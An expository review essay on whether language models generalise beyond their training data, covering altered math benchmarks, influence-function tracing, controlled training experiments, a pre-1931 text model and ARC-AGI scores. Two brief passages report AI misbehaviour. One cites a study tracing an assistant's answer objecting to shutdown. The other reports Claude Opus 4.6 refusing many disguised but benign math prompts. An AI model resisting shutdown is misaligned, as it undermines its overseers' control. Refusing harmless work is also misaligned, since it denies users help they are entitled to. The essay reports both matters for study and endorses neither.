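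In *Robust Reasoning Benchmark*, Golikov, Opryshko and colleagues (2026) used harder problems and stranger changes. They took questions from the 2024 and 2025 American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a competition for school students, and disguised them in 13 ways, such as reversing the order of the words or mixing the letters of two problems together. Each prompt explained how to undo the disguise. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro largely coped, while the accuracy of open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, fell by as much as 54% on average. Claude Opus 4.6 was the exception among the leading models because it refused many of the prompts, which doesn't show that it was unable to solve them.

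The result shows that GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro can handle text in forms that hardly anyone writes. It is weaker evidence about their mathematical ability, because once a model has decoded a problem, it has the original competition problem, which may well have been in its training data. The failures are also hard to interpret, because some of the loss in accuracy on disguised problems may come from the long text a model writes while decoding. When Golikov and colleagues gave open-weight models several ordinary problems in one prompt, accuracy on the last problem fell.

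Models can close the gap in accuracy between original and altered problems without generalising better. Wu et al. and Mirzadeh et al. published their altered problems, so later models may have trained on those problems or similar ones. An alteration therefore stays unfamiliar only for a while, and the most informative 2026 results come from alterations that researchers had just invented.

### Well-known datasets and new ones

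Another approach compares models' performance on material they have probably read about with their performance on newly created material, without altering any problems. Venkatesh, Kurapath and Melkote (2026), in *Algorithmic Blindness in Large Language Models*, did this with causal discovery algorithms, which estimate from data which variables influence which others. They asked eight models to predict how well four of these algorithms would perform on 13 datasets. Nine were standard datasets that researchers have written about for years, and the other four were new. Each prediction was a range, and it counted as correct if it contained the average result of 100 runs.

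The models' predictions were correct 17.7% of the time for the well-known datasets and 11.7% for the new ones. Randomly chosen ranges were correct 36.5% of the time. Venkatesh and colleagues conclude that models have learned a lot about these algorithms from text but can't work out how the algorithms will behave, and that their correct predictions come partly from memorized results.

The first conclusion has more support than the second. Dataset size confounds the comparison between old and new datasets. The models were correct 20.3% of the time on the smallest new dataset, which has 12 variables, but only 6.2% of the time on the largest, which has 60. The first figure is higher than their average on the well-known datasets. Venkatesh and colleagues also point out that the models' answers differed more from each other on the new datasets, as one would expect if the models had no published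 figures to recall. But on the well-known dataset where the answers differed most, they differed about as much as on the larger new ones.

Claude Opus 4.6 reversed the pattern, getting 36% correct on the well-known datasets and 47% on the new ones. Venkatesh and colleagues still attribute its success to memory, because the model did worse on new data for LiNGAM, the algorithm with the most published results. That score comes from 16 predictions, and two or three more correct ones would have removed the difference. Two of the three prompts also told the models to give only numbers, so the study is weak evidence of what they can do when they reason at length.

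### Whether altered problems are harder

All of these tests depend on the altered problem being as difficult as the original, which is hard to guarantee. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that sums in base 9 have slightly more digits on average. They also asked models to name a particular note of a well-known tune in an unusual key. Musicians often do this by recalling the note in the usual key and then converting it, which takes two steps instead of one. GSM-Symbolic's longer problems, which add one or two conditions, are also both less familiar and more work to solve. *An Investigation of Robustness of LLMs in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) makes a similar criticism of MATH-Perturb, an altered mathematics test whose hard versions are not equivalent to the originals.

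Altering a problem can also make it require a separate skill that the model lacks. Researchers had found that models did much worse on puzzles such as "abc is to abd as ijk is to what?" when the alphabet was shuffled, and took this as a sign that models can't reason by analogy about unfamiliar material. *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models* (2024) argues that the models could see the analogy but failed because finding the next letter in a shuffled alphabet requires counting positions in a list, which language models do badly.

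People also do worse on unfamiliar forms. Most adults would add more slowly in base 9 and make more mistakes, but that wouldn't mean they can't add. Wu and colleagues expected that people would reach the right answer given enough time, but did not test this. Mirzadeh and colleagues wrote that the results of a schoolchild who understood the mathematics would vary less than the models' did, but they did not test schoolchildren. Without a comparison with people, a drop in accuracy shows that familiarity helps a model, but not that it helps models more than people.

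In *Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models*, Guiomar, Torre and colleagues (2026) gave people and models the same newly designed task. One of four buttons shows red 90% of the time and the others show it half the time. The player tries buttons for between two and 15 rounds and then names the biased one. People succeeded in about 61% of games, about as often as the best models, while perfect play would succeed in 67.8%. Several models that reasoned at length drew conclusions from the evidence at least as well as people, but every model was worse than people at choosing which button to try. The study shows that the best models can match people on a task neither has practised, but it can't measure the effect of unfamiliarity because it has no familiar version of the game.

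### What a frequency effect can show

Suppose a model has stored the answers to a share $m$ of the questions and works out the rest by a general procedure, with accuracy $g$. Its overall accuracy is

$$A=m+(1-m)\,g$$

Suppose a model has memorised the answers to 90% of common questions and 10% of rare ones, and answers the rest with a procedure that works half the time. It scores 95% on common questions and 55% on rare ones. The 40-point gap shows that the data matters, but the model uses the same procedure on both. If the procedure improves to 95%, the scores become 99.5% and 95.5%, and the gap shrinks to 4 points even though the model has memorised just as much as before.

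Accuracy on the rare questions is therefore better evidence about the procedure than the size of the gap. GPT-J scored at most 22.4% on multiplication with rare numbers, which suggests that it had little of the procedure for multiplying. GPT-4 scored 88.4% in base 9 after 16 examples, which suggests that it had much of the procedure for that task.

Frequency can also affect how reliably a model carries out each step. GPT-4's scores on two-digit sums are consistent with getting each column right 99% of the time in base 10 and 62% of the time in base 9. At that rate, it should get about 15% of four-digit sums right in base 9, and it got 14.6%. In base 11, the same calculation gives 32%, but GPT-4 scored only 8.9%, so independent column errors can't be the whole explanation. Still, the base 9 result shows that a low score is compatible with a general procedure that the model executes badly.

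The difference matters for forecasting because a model with no procedure for unfamiliar cases needs new data for each one, while a model that has a procedure but often makes mistakes may improve on all of them at once with longer reasoning or better training. The rise in scores on altered problems since 2023 fits the second description better, unless developers added the missing cases to the training data. To rule that out, researchers need experiments in which they know what the training data contains and can change it.

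## Experiments that trace or change the training data

A drop in accuracy on altered problems suggests that a model depends on its training data, but it doesn't show which documents the model learned from or what it learned from them. Researchers can estimate which documents made a finished model more likely to give a particular answer. They can also train a new model on chosen data, leaving something out to test whether the model can perform a task without it. Tracing works on large models trained on ordinary text, but its results are approximate. Controlled training gives more reliable results, though most of them are about small models.

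### How influence functions work

The direct way to measure a document's effect is to delete it, train the model again and compare the results. Repeating this for millions of documents would take far too much computation, so researchers use influence functions, which estimate the effect from the finished model.

A simple example is a model with a single parameter, its guess at the price of a loaf, trained on three documents that give prices of 2, 3 and 7. Training minimises the squared error, so the parameter settles at the average, 4. The third document's price is 3 above this guess and the document is a third of the data, so deleting it should lower the guess by about 3 ÷ 3 = 1, to 3. Training again on the other two documents would give 2.5. The estimate is rough because deleting a third of the data is a big change, and it would be much closer for one document among millions.

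For a language model, the influence of a document $x$ on an answer is

$$\mathcal{I}(x)=-\nabla_\theta f^{\top}\,H^{-1}\,\nabla_\theta L(x)$$

Here $\nabla_\theta L(x)$ is how the model's error on the document changes with each parameter, and $\nabla_\theta f$ is how the log-probability of the answer changes with each parameter. The Hessian $H$ describes how sharply the total training error rises as the parameters move away from their trained values, which limits how far one document can shift them. A score of 1 means the document raises the log-probability of the answer by 1.

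$H$ has a row and a column for every parameter, so nobody can calculate it exactly for a large model. In *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023) scaled an approximation up to models with as many as 52 billion parameters. They traced one answer in which an AI assistant objected to being shut down. For a model with 810 million parameters, the most influential passages shared only words with the answer, such as "continue" and "existing". For the 52-billion-parameter model, they included a scene from a novel in which a crew has to abandon the computer Hal, and a story about a man close to death in a desert. The larger model seems to have learned from passages with a related meaning. Influence on a typical answer also came from many documents, which counts against the idea that models mostly repeat a few memorised passages.

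### Documents behind facts and documents behind reasoning

In *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024) used influence functions to compare how models recall facts with how they do mathematics. They scored 5 million pretraining documents for their influence on 80 answers from each of two Cohere models, with 7 billion and 35 billion parameters. Half of the questions were about facts, such as the height of the tallest mountain, and half were about simple mathematics, such as (7 − 4) × 7 or the slope of a line through two points.

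The 500 most influential documents contained the answer to 55% of the factual questions for the smaller model and 30% for the larger one. For the mathematical questions, the answer appeared only twice for the smaller model and never for the larger. When Ruis and colleagues searched part of the sample, they did find documents with the result of at least one step for 13 of the 20 arithmetic questions, but these documents were not among the most influential.

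The influential documents often showed how to do the calculation. For all 20 slope questions, the 100 most influential documents for the larger model included code or mathematics for finding a slope, such as a JavaScript function that works out the equation of a line. A document that helped with one slope question also tended to help with others with different numbers. This pattern was mostly absent for control questions that looked similar but needed no reasoning.

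On the scale of coverage, this is good evidence that the models applied a familiar procedure to new values. The study also partly supports the critics, because a document's influence on one type of mathematics problem generally did not predict its influence on another. The models therefore seem to have learned each procedure largely from documents about it. Code may be an exception, since it was unusually influential for every type of problem tested.

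The 5 million documents were only a sample of the pretraining data, so the study could have missed a rare document that contained an answer and mattered more than any in the sample. Ruis and colleagues think this unlikely, because the documents they found were clearly relevant and a model should not need rare documents to subtract and multiply small numbers.

Influence functions may also be unreliable. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?*, found that they performed poorly in most tests. They blamed the approximations and, more fundamentally, that a change in a model's parameters need not produce a matching change in its behaviour. Ruis and colleagues had checked their version by deleting influential documents from a model's fine-tuning data and training it again. Accuracy fell more than when they deleted the same number of documents at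 random, which supports the rankings, but only for fine-tuning. Grosse and colleagues also expect influence functions to miss the formation of complex circuits, which are groups of components inside a model that carry out a calculation together. If a model acquires a general procedure by forming such a circuit, tracing documents may not reveal it.

### Recalling two facts in a row

Interpretability researchers look for circuits directly. Much of their work concerns questions such as "What is the capital of the state that contains Dallas?" To answer without writing out the steps, a model has to recall Texas and then use it to recall Austin. It processes the question in a stack of layers, each working on the output of the one below. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) describes earlier studies in which models correctly retrieved the middle fact (Texas in this example), but the higher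 layers often didn't use it. A model can therefore know both facts and still get the question wrong.

*Examining Two Hop Reasoning Through Information Content Scaling* (2025) suggests one reason. In its experiments, models that answered directly could use a fact in one step of a two-step question only if they had seen it in the same step of another two-step question. A model that had learned the capital of Texas from one-step questions would, in effect, have to learn it again to use it as a second step.

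Chain of thought makes this easier because the model can write "Texas" and then read it back. In the same experiments, models that wrote out the middle fact could always use a second fact that had never appeared in that position in training, but they always failed when the starting point (the equivalent of Dallas) was new.

*Compositional Generalization from Learned Skills via CoT Training* (2025) found that even a two-layer model can learn a two-stage circuit when its training data includes the intermediate steps. A model trained only on two-step problems couldn't solve three-step problems directly, but it succeeded when the researchers split a three-step problem into two two-step ones. It had the parts of the solution but hadn't learned to continue past the second step.

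### Working out what no document states

Johannes Treutlein and colleagues, in *Connecting the Dots* (2024), tested whether a model could infer a fact from many documents, none of which stated it. Besides the unnamed Python functions, they used unnamed places. They fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on the distances between "City 50337" and well-known cities, all at least 2,000 kilometres away. The model could then say that the city was Paris without writing out any reasoning, and it beat the baseline on questions about the city's country and typical food.

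When the researchers put up to 200 of the training examples in the model's prompt instead of fine-tuning it on them, it essentially failed. This suggests that the model identified the city during fine-tuning, rather than recalling the distances and solving the puzzle when asked. GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on every task the researchers gave to both. But the ability was unreliable, and GPT-3.5 failed to learn some of the functions at all.

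Tsvi Benson-Tilsen objects that such a model only attaches a name to concepts it already has. This fits the city experiment well, since pretraining had already taught the model about Paris. It fits another task less well, in which the outputs came from a mixture of two functions, such as $x-1$ and $3x$. The data contained no name for the functions or the mixture, and the model had to infer that there were two functions. But subtraction and multiplication were familiar concepts, so the main point of the objection still holds. To test it properly, researchers have to know that a concept was missing from the training data.

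### Combining operations in a new way

Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?*, controlled the data completely by training small models from scratch on letter puzzles that used two operations. One replaces each letter with the letter 13 places later in the alphabet, so BAKE becomes ONXR. The other moves the first letter to the end, so BAKE becomes AKEB. The models learned to apply two operations in a row and write out each step.

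When tested on pairs of operations from training, the models got 100% of complete solutions right. In another experiment, training included every pair except moving a letter twice. On that missing pair, the models got the intermediate steps right every time but scored 0.01% on the full solution, although training had included the operation itself. Zhao and colleagues think the models used the most similar pair they had seen. Given BAKE, they would correctly move the B to get AKEB, but then replace the letters to get NXRO instead of moving the A to get KEBA.

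Conversely, models trained on the two different operations in one order and tested on the reverse order got every final answer right but every intermediate step wrong. The operations give the same result in either order, so the models could follow the order they had learned and still reach the correct answer.

Small changes in length and format also caused errors. Models trained on four-letter strings failed on strings of three or five letters, often adding or dropping letters to match the length they were trained on. Inserting a stray token into the question lowered accuracy. But the models quickly overcame their failures on new pairs when only about 0.015% of the fine-tuning data showed the missing kind of problem.

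Zhao and colleagues concluded that chain-of-thought reasoning is "a brittle mirage" outside the training distribution. They support this with a theorem, which says that, leaving out a term that shrinks as the training set grows,

$$R_{\text{test}}\le \hat R_{\text{train}}+2B\,\Delta$$

where $R_{\text{test}}$ is the expected error on the test, $\hat R_{\text{train}}$ is the error in training, $B$ is the largest possible error and $\Delta$, between 0 and 1, measures how much the test differs from the training data. The theorem limits how badly a model can do and doesn't predict that it will do badly. If all the training strings have four letters and all the test strings have five, $\Delta$ is 1 and the limit is at least $2B$, twice the largest possible error. The theorem then allows any result, including a perfect score, so the case for a mirage depends on the experiments.

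### How much data two steps need

Chang and colleagues measured how much data a model needs before it can combine two steps reliably. In the bakery example, the flour and fat determine a dough code, and the code and topping determine the price. With 50 possible values for each ingredient, there are 50³ = 125,000 combinations. The training data uses 70% of the entries in each of the two rules, so a model could learn both steps for about 61,000 combinations. Models built like GPT-2 went abruptly from failing on unseen combinations among these 61,000 to almost complete success when the training set reached about 20,000 examples, a third of the 61,000.

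With $n$ possible values for each ingredient, Chang and colleagues proved that a learner relying on such substitutions needs roughly $n^c$ examples, where

$$c=2.5-\frac{0.5}{k}$$

and $k$ is the number of shared contexts it needs before treating two pairs of ingredients as interchangeable. If $k$ is 2, then $c$ is 2.25, and the measured value was 2.26. At that rate, ten times as many values for each ingredient would require about 180 times as much data, or 3.6 million examples. The number of combinations would grow a thousandfold, so the share needed for training would fall from a third to about 6%. For a task with three steps, the data would have to grow 380-fold, or 58-fold if the examples wrote out the intermediate results.

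Both sides can use this result. The models handled most combinations without having seen them, which is generalisation. But the data they needed grew steeply, and at the same rate for models with 1.5 billion parameters as for models with 68 million.

Chang and colleagues also looked inside a trained model and found that it represented pairs of ingredients with the same dough code in similar ways, although the code never appeared in the training data. Further tests showed that the model used these groups to produce its answers. This is a small piece of evidence against the view that models can only attach labels to concepts they already have, because the model formed a category that nobody had named by learning which pairs behaved alike. However, the category was very simple, and the model needed thousands of examples to form it.

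A slight change to the task, letting the fat also affect the price directly, prevented the model from forming a general category. It grouped the pairs separately for each fat instead. After extremely long training on nearly all the combinations, it reached 96% accuracy but still had no single representation of the dough code. An accuracy test alone would not have revealed this. Writing out the code in the training examples helped only partly.

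### When seeing more makes a wrong rule easier to learn

Even if every training example follows the right rule, a model may learn a different rule that fits the same examples. In *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) trained small models to evaluate nested expressions, keeping only the last digit of each result. In add(square(double(2)), 1), doubling gives 4, squaring gives 16, which becomes 6, and adding 1 gives 7. One model used ordinary chain of thought and could read everything it had written. A recursive model solved each part separately, saw only that part while working on it, and passed back only the answer.

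Both were almost perfect on expressions whose working was no longer than in training. Beyond that length, their accuracy diverged:

| Length of working, as a multiple of the training limit | Ordinary chain of thought | Recursive model |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 to 1 | 99.6% | 99.6% |
| 1 to 1.25 | 79.0% | 99.3% |
| 1.25 to 1.5 | 24.5% | 99.3% |
| 2 to 2.5 | 10.6% | 98.6% |
| Over 5 | 9.7% | 76.4% |

To find out what the ordinary model had learned, Yang and colleagues planted shortcuts in new training data. In one version, a value from deep inside the calculation always equalled the final answer. The ordinary model scored 100% while this held, but when it no longer held, accuracy fell to 7.0% and 92.7% of its answers matched the planted value. The recursive model, which had no access to that value when it produced the final answer, scored 87.3%. Five other shortcuts had similar effects.

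This happens because a learner tends to prefer the simplest rule that fits its data, and extra text can make a simple wrong rule available. Suppose a model must recognise strings of zeros followed by an equal number of ones, and its training data contains every string of up to four digits. Only 01 and 0011 qualify, so memorising them may be simpler than learning to compare the numbers of zeros and ones.

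Yang and colleagues conclude that "coverage can hurt", where coverage means the range of rules a model can express when it sees the whole text, not the amount of training data. More varied data would probably have helped the ordinary model, because examples in which the planted value was wrong would have ruled out the shortcut. The training examples demonstrated the correct procedure in full, but the model still learned something else, so finding a method in the training data doesn't prove that a model uses it.

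### Whether small-model results carry over

The models trained from scratch in these experiments had at most 3 billion parameters, far fewer than the strongest models of 2026. Zhao and colleagues saw similar failures in models with 62,000 to 3 billion parameters, and similar trends when they fine-tuned two larger general-purpose models, Llama 3 8B and Qwen3 14B, on the letter puzzles.

The difference in training data is probably more important. A model that has only seen two operations on letters is unlikely to learn that operations can be combined freely. A frontier model has seen a wide variety of procedures in many orders, and could learn this as a general fact. GPT-4's success with base-9 addition after 16 examples suggests that it had learned something like this. Real tasks also allow ways of generalising that the bakery's random rules exclude. Fine-tuning a general model on a narrow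 puzzle doesn't remove the problem, because the narrow training may teach the model to treat every question as a familiar one.

So the very low scores are poor predictors of how frontier models will score. The tendency to learn shortcuts is more likely to carry over, since a larger model can also fit its data with a wrong rule. Varied data leaves fewer wrong rules that fit, but developers can't easily tell which ones remain, so some failures will probably stay hidden until a model is used in unusual conditions. The failures on the letter puzzles were easy to fix, which suggests that developers may be able to fix many of these hidden failures quickly once they appear.

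### Talkie, a model trained on text from before 1931

To test a larger model on a concept it wasn't trained on, researchers need a large body of ordinary text that lacks the concept, such as old books and newspapers. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) describes a model with 13 billion parameters trained on 260 billion tokens of English text from before 1931, including scientific journals, patents and court decisions. The developers also trained a second model on modern web pages, using the same architecture and the same amount of computation, according to their model page, talkie-lm's *talkie 13b*.

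Differences between the twins should therefore come from the text, but not all of them come from missing knowledge. Software transcribed the old pages and made many errors. In a separate experiment, Levine and colleagues found that training on conventional machine transcriptions was only 30% as efficient as training on human transcriptions of the same texts. Simple automatic cleaning raised this to 70%.

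Talkie did worse than its twin on standard benchmarks. Removing questions that would have made no sense in 1930 roughly halved the gap. The two models performed similarly on basic language understanding and numeracy, which suggests that a model can learn those skills from quite different collections of text and doesn't need the modern web.

Some modern knowledge leaked in through misdated documents or introductions and footnotes added later. Talkie had information about the United Nations and the division of Germany after the Second World War. The conversational version also had modern influences because the developers used Anthropic's Claude models to judge its answers and generate practice conversations.

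In the most relevant test, models trained on old text had to write programs in Python, a language that appeared about sixty years after their training data ended. The prompt contained a few Python functions as examples, and the models had 100 attempts at each problem. They solved far fewer problems than models trained on the modern web, though they slowly improved with scale. All their correct programs were either a single simple line or a small change to an example.

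In the most interesting success, the prompt contained a function that encodes a message by moving each letter five places along the alphabet, and Talkie had to write the decoder. It copied the function and changed a plus sign to a minus sign. Levine and colleagues think this suggests an understanding of inverse functions. It may, but a model that copied the example and made small random changes could also find the answer within 100 attempts. The evidence would be more convincing if Talkie made that change much more often than other changes that leave a working program.

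### Hassabis's 1911 test

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has proposed training a model only on text up to 1911 and seeing whether it can independently discover general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. This is a much harder test of the same kind.

General relativity explains gravity as the curvature of space and time. Many of its ingredients existed by 1911. Einstein had published special relativity and argued that the effects of gravity are locally the same as those of acceleration. Mathematicians had developed the geometry of curved spaces, and astronomers knew that Mercury's orbit shifted slightly more than Newton's theory predicted. But no theory joined them yet, so a model would have to find the central idea as well as combine the parts.

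The test's result could also be checked. In 1911, Einstein calculated how much the Sun's gravity bends starlight and got half the value that general relativity gives. A model that only repeated its sources would give his 1911 value.

Talkie can't be used for this test, because its training data continues for 15 years after Einstein's discovery. Levine and colleagues suggest similar tests using later inventions, such as the helicopter Igor Sikorsky patented in 1935 and the computing machines Alan Turing described in 1936. They don't report trying these or the 1911 test. So far they have measured how hard short descriptions of nearly 5,000 historical events are for the model to predict. The difficulty rises for events after 1930, particularly those of the 1950s and 1960s, and then levels off. This measures how well the model predicts later events, which is much easier than making a discovery.

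If a model failed the 1911 test today, the result would be weak evidence about language models in general. Levine and colleagues estimate that they could collect well over a trillion tokens of historical text, enough for a model about as capable as GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT. GPT-3.5 was far from able to do original physics, even though it was trained on modern text. A model about that capable would probably fail the test even if language models can form new concepts. Much of the relevant physics was also published in German, while Talkie's text is mainly English.

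A success would be far more informative if the researchers could rule out leaks. A single later footnote about curved space-time or a carelessly worded prompt might supply the central idea.

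## Tests designed so that training data cannot help

Researchers can invent tasks that the training data cannot contain and see how well a model learns them on the spot. The best-known tests of this kind are the ARC-AGI benchmarks, which François Chollet began in 2019 with a set of visual puzzles. For years, people found the puzzles easy and language models did badly at them. By December 2026, AI systems scored above 90% on the second version and up to 100% on the third. The improvement means either that models have become better at learning new tasks or that developers have prepared them for this kind of task.

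### How an ARC puzzle works

Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, typically three. A hidden rule turns the first grid of each pair into the second. The solver has to find the rule and apply it to a new grid, with two attempts allowed. In this invented and very easy example, the digits stand for colours and 0 is an empty cell:

$$\begin{bmatrix}2&2&0&0\\2&0&0&0\\0&0&0&5\end{bmatrix}\to\begin{bmatrix}2&2&0&0\\2&0&0&0\\0&0&0&0\end{bmatrix}\qquad\begin{bmatrix}2&0&0&0\\0&0&0&7\\0&0&7&7\end{bmatrix}\to\begin{bmatrix}0&0&0&0\\0&0&0&7\\0&0&7&7\end{bmatrix}$$

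The first pair fits several rules, such as keeping the 2s, the leftmost shape, the highest shape or the largest one. In the second pair the surviving shape has a different colour and is lower and further right, so the rule must concern size or form. Now the solver gets the test grid:

$$\begin{bmatrix}8&8&0&6\\8&8&0&6\\0&0&0&6\end{bmatrix}$$

The rule "keep the largest shape" leaves the square of 8s. "Keep the shape with three cells" also fits both examples, but it leaves the line of 6s. A sensible solver would submit the square first and the line on the second attempt. Real puzzles can be as large as 30 by 30 cells, and their examples are supposed to fit only one rule.

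Chollet expected memorised skill to fail because every puzzle has a different rule, so a stored solution to one doesn't help with the next. Official scores come from hidden puzzles. Factual knowledge doesn't help either, since the puzzles assume only ideas that children have by about age four, such as objects and small numbers. This fits Chollet's definition of intelligence as efficiency in acquiring skills, because everyone starts with the same basic ideas and gets about three examples per puzzle.

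However, Vakde notes in *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents* that every concept in the evaluation puzzles of ARC-AGI-1, the original version, also occurs in its training puzzles. The test therefore measures whether a solver can infer an unfamiliar rule made of familiar concepts. Even a perfect score would not meet Benson-Tilsen's standard, which requires the solver to create the concepts itself.

People do well on these puzzles. Two people who tried the private puzzles of ARC-AGI-1 scored 97% and 98%. For ARC-AGI-2, between two and ten members of the public tried each puzzle, and ARC Prize kept only puzzles that at least two of them solved. Some people can therefore solve each ARC-AGI-2 puzzle, but a typical person might not solve them all.

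### Search, practice and cost

Larger base models scored only slightly better on ARC-AGI-1. Progress came from methods that let a system adapt to each puzzle. The winners of the 2024 contest used test-time training, in which a pretrained model adjusts its parameters on a new puzzle's examples before answering. Reasoning models, starting with OpenAI's o3 in December 2024, raised scores much further. A model that reasons at length can propose a rule, check it against the examples and try another if it fails.

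ARC Prize released ARC-AGI-2 in early 2025, with the same format and harder rules. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) reports that the winner of that year's contest scored 24% at $0.20 per puzzle. The winner combined test-time training with large numbers of machine-generated practice puzzles, so part of its success came from broader training coverage. Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 31% at $0.81 per puzzle. With software from Poetiq that made it repeatedly test and revise its solutions, the same model scored 54% at $31 per puzzle, 38 times the cost.

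A year later, a system by Yi-Chia Chen scored 91.25% on the private puzzles, and three other teams also passed the 85% needed for the Grand Prize (Faisal 2026, *ARC Prize 2026*). The contest limits computing power, so these systems were also cheap to run. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder 2026) describes one that scored 87.22% on the public leaderboard, using four graphics processors for twelve hours. Several copies of an open-weight language model write and test programs that transform the grids, and another step inspects and revises the results. Frieder credits many complementary choices, including compressing the model and, in one submission, further reinforcement learning.

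Some much simpler systems can also solve some of the puzzles. Case and Danger's *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* describes one with no neural network. It searches for short programs that reproduce the examples, and it scored 13.33% on the public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles at $0.000035 per puzzle. Its designers supplied the basic ideas it searches with. But if a simple search can solve more than one puzzle in eight, those puzzles require less general intelligence than their reputation suggests.

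There is also evidence that the largest models had trained on ARC material. When Chollet's team gave Gemini 3 Deep Think grids of bare numbers, it wrote in its reasoning that 3 was green and 6 was magenta. Those are ARC's colour codes, and the prompt mentioned neither ARC nor colours. Chollet and colleagues conclude that the training data contained a good deal of ARC material. They think the hidden puzzles resemble the public ones closely enough that training on the public ones helped, and they don't claim that Gemini had seen the hidden ones. They could not measure how much the training helped, or tell whether Google had included the material on purpose.

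### ARC-AGI-3, games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, which came out in March 2026, replaces the puzzles with small video games. At each step the player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and a list of permitted actions. The player isn't told the rules, which cells form an object, or what counts as winning, and has to find these out by acting.

The score depends on how few actions a player needs. ARC Prize tested about 500 members of the public and set the baseline for each level at the median number of actions among those who completed it. A system gets 100% if it completes every level in that many actions or fewer. The average person scores far less, because the baseline leaves out people who gave up. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average tester scored 48% on the public games.

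At first, models could barely play. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* gives scores of 0.43% for GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Claude Opus 4.7. In one common failure, a model understood an action's local effect but misunderstood the game as a whole.

Part of the trouble came from the harness, the software that connects a model to the game. ARC Prize's standard harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest moves once the record grew too long. The model kept only brief notes and had to work out much of the game again at each step. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised old material instead of deleting it, GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%.

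The newest models do far better in both setups. These are their scores on the hidden games:

| Model | Standard harness | Developer's own memory features |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol (July 2026) | 7.8% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | – |

Many reports compared Astra's 99.9% in OpenAI's setup with Sol's 7.8% in the standard one, a mismatch that *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* (Constantin, 2026) points out. Within the standard setup, the rise from 7.8% to 62.7% in under two months is still very large. Memory also seems to matter more than long reasoning. With its reasoning setting at "none", Astra scored 96.7% in OpenAI's setup, well above its best result in the standard one. The 99.9% run cost about $19,000, less than the $26,000 for the 62.7% run.

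According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, Astra beat the human baseline on 96% of levels and used 52% fewer actions on average. ARC Prize had wrongly predicted that people would continue to learn the games in fewer actions than AI, even after AI could finish them. Astra invented a shorthand for each game's objects and rules, and used it to plan several moves ahead. ARC Prize calls this a major advance but doesn't claim that Astra is AGI, since the games are small and predictable and have fixed goals.

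### Exploring first and answering later

A player can win a game without understanding much of it. Warrier, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking World-Model Learning with Environment-Level Queries*, therefore separated learning from testing. They built 43 small grid worlds whose objects follow hidden rules. A person or model explores a world for as long as it likes, with no goal or reward, and can restart at any time. The test comes afterwards, in an altered version of the world:

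$$\tau:(\mathcal{M},\xi)\mapsto(\mathcal{M}',R,H)$$

Here $\mathcal{M}$ is the world the player explored and $\xi$ is the particular question. The function $\tau$ turns them into the altered world $\mathcal{M}'$, a scoring rule $R$ and a number of steps $H$. The player knows the type of test in advance but learns the details only after it finishes exploring.

There are three types of test. Suppose clicking releases a drop of water, and a plant grows whenever a drop touches it. In the first type, the player watches a partly covered sequence and fills in what is behind the cover at the end. In the second, the plant stops responding to water at some point, and the player has to report when the old rule first fails. In the third, the player plans a series of clicks to produce a given arrangement of plants. A player who had only found a routine that made plants grow could fail all three.

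Across 129 such tests, 517 people did substantially better than five leading models. Warrier and colleagues attribute the gap to how the models explored and how they revised their beliefs. Models were also worse than people at choosing what to try in the button game that Guiomar and colleagues gave to both.

Both findings predate Astra, whose efficiency in ARC-AGI-3 suggests that exploration has improved a great deal. But ARC-AGI-3 rewards reaching the goal, and a player can do that while misunderstanding every rule that doesn't affect the goal. Running Astra on the grid worlds would show whether it learns how a world works or only what it needs to win.

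### How much data a learner needs

Astra needs few actions to learn a game, but it had a great deal of training first. A person who heard and read 20,000 words a day would take in about 150 million words by the age of 20. The K2 Team's largest model was pretrained on 15.1 trillion tokens, roughly 100,000 times as many. If the person took in 100,000 words a day instead, the ratio would still be about 20,000.

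The comparison is somewhat unfair to models. People also learn from seeing and handling things, and evolution has prepared their brains to learn. Models are also trained on text about far more subjects than any person reads about, so much of their data goes towards knowledge that no single person has. Even so, Tsvi Benson-Tilsen takes their need for so much data as evidence that they lack important parts of a strong mind.

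Demski thought that companies could reduce that need with the BabyLM methods, which had matched GPT-2 using a human-sized amount of text, and that their models might also generalise better. Benson-Tilsen considers matching GPT-2 a weak result. That seems right, because Demski's own ladder puts GPT-2's writing at middle-school level, and people who have encountered that much language can do many things that GPT-2 could not. The BabyLM results show that this much text is enough to learn fluent grammar, but not whether it is enough to learn those other abilities.

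Benson-Tilsen set a harder test by predicting that models would not soon match those of 2025 using 300 times less data. But if K2's data were cut 300-fold, 50 billion tokens would remain, still more than 300 times what the imaginary 20-year-old has encountered. Proving Benson-Tilsen wrong would therefore close only part of the gap in data between models and people.

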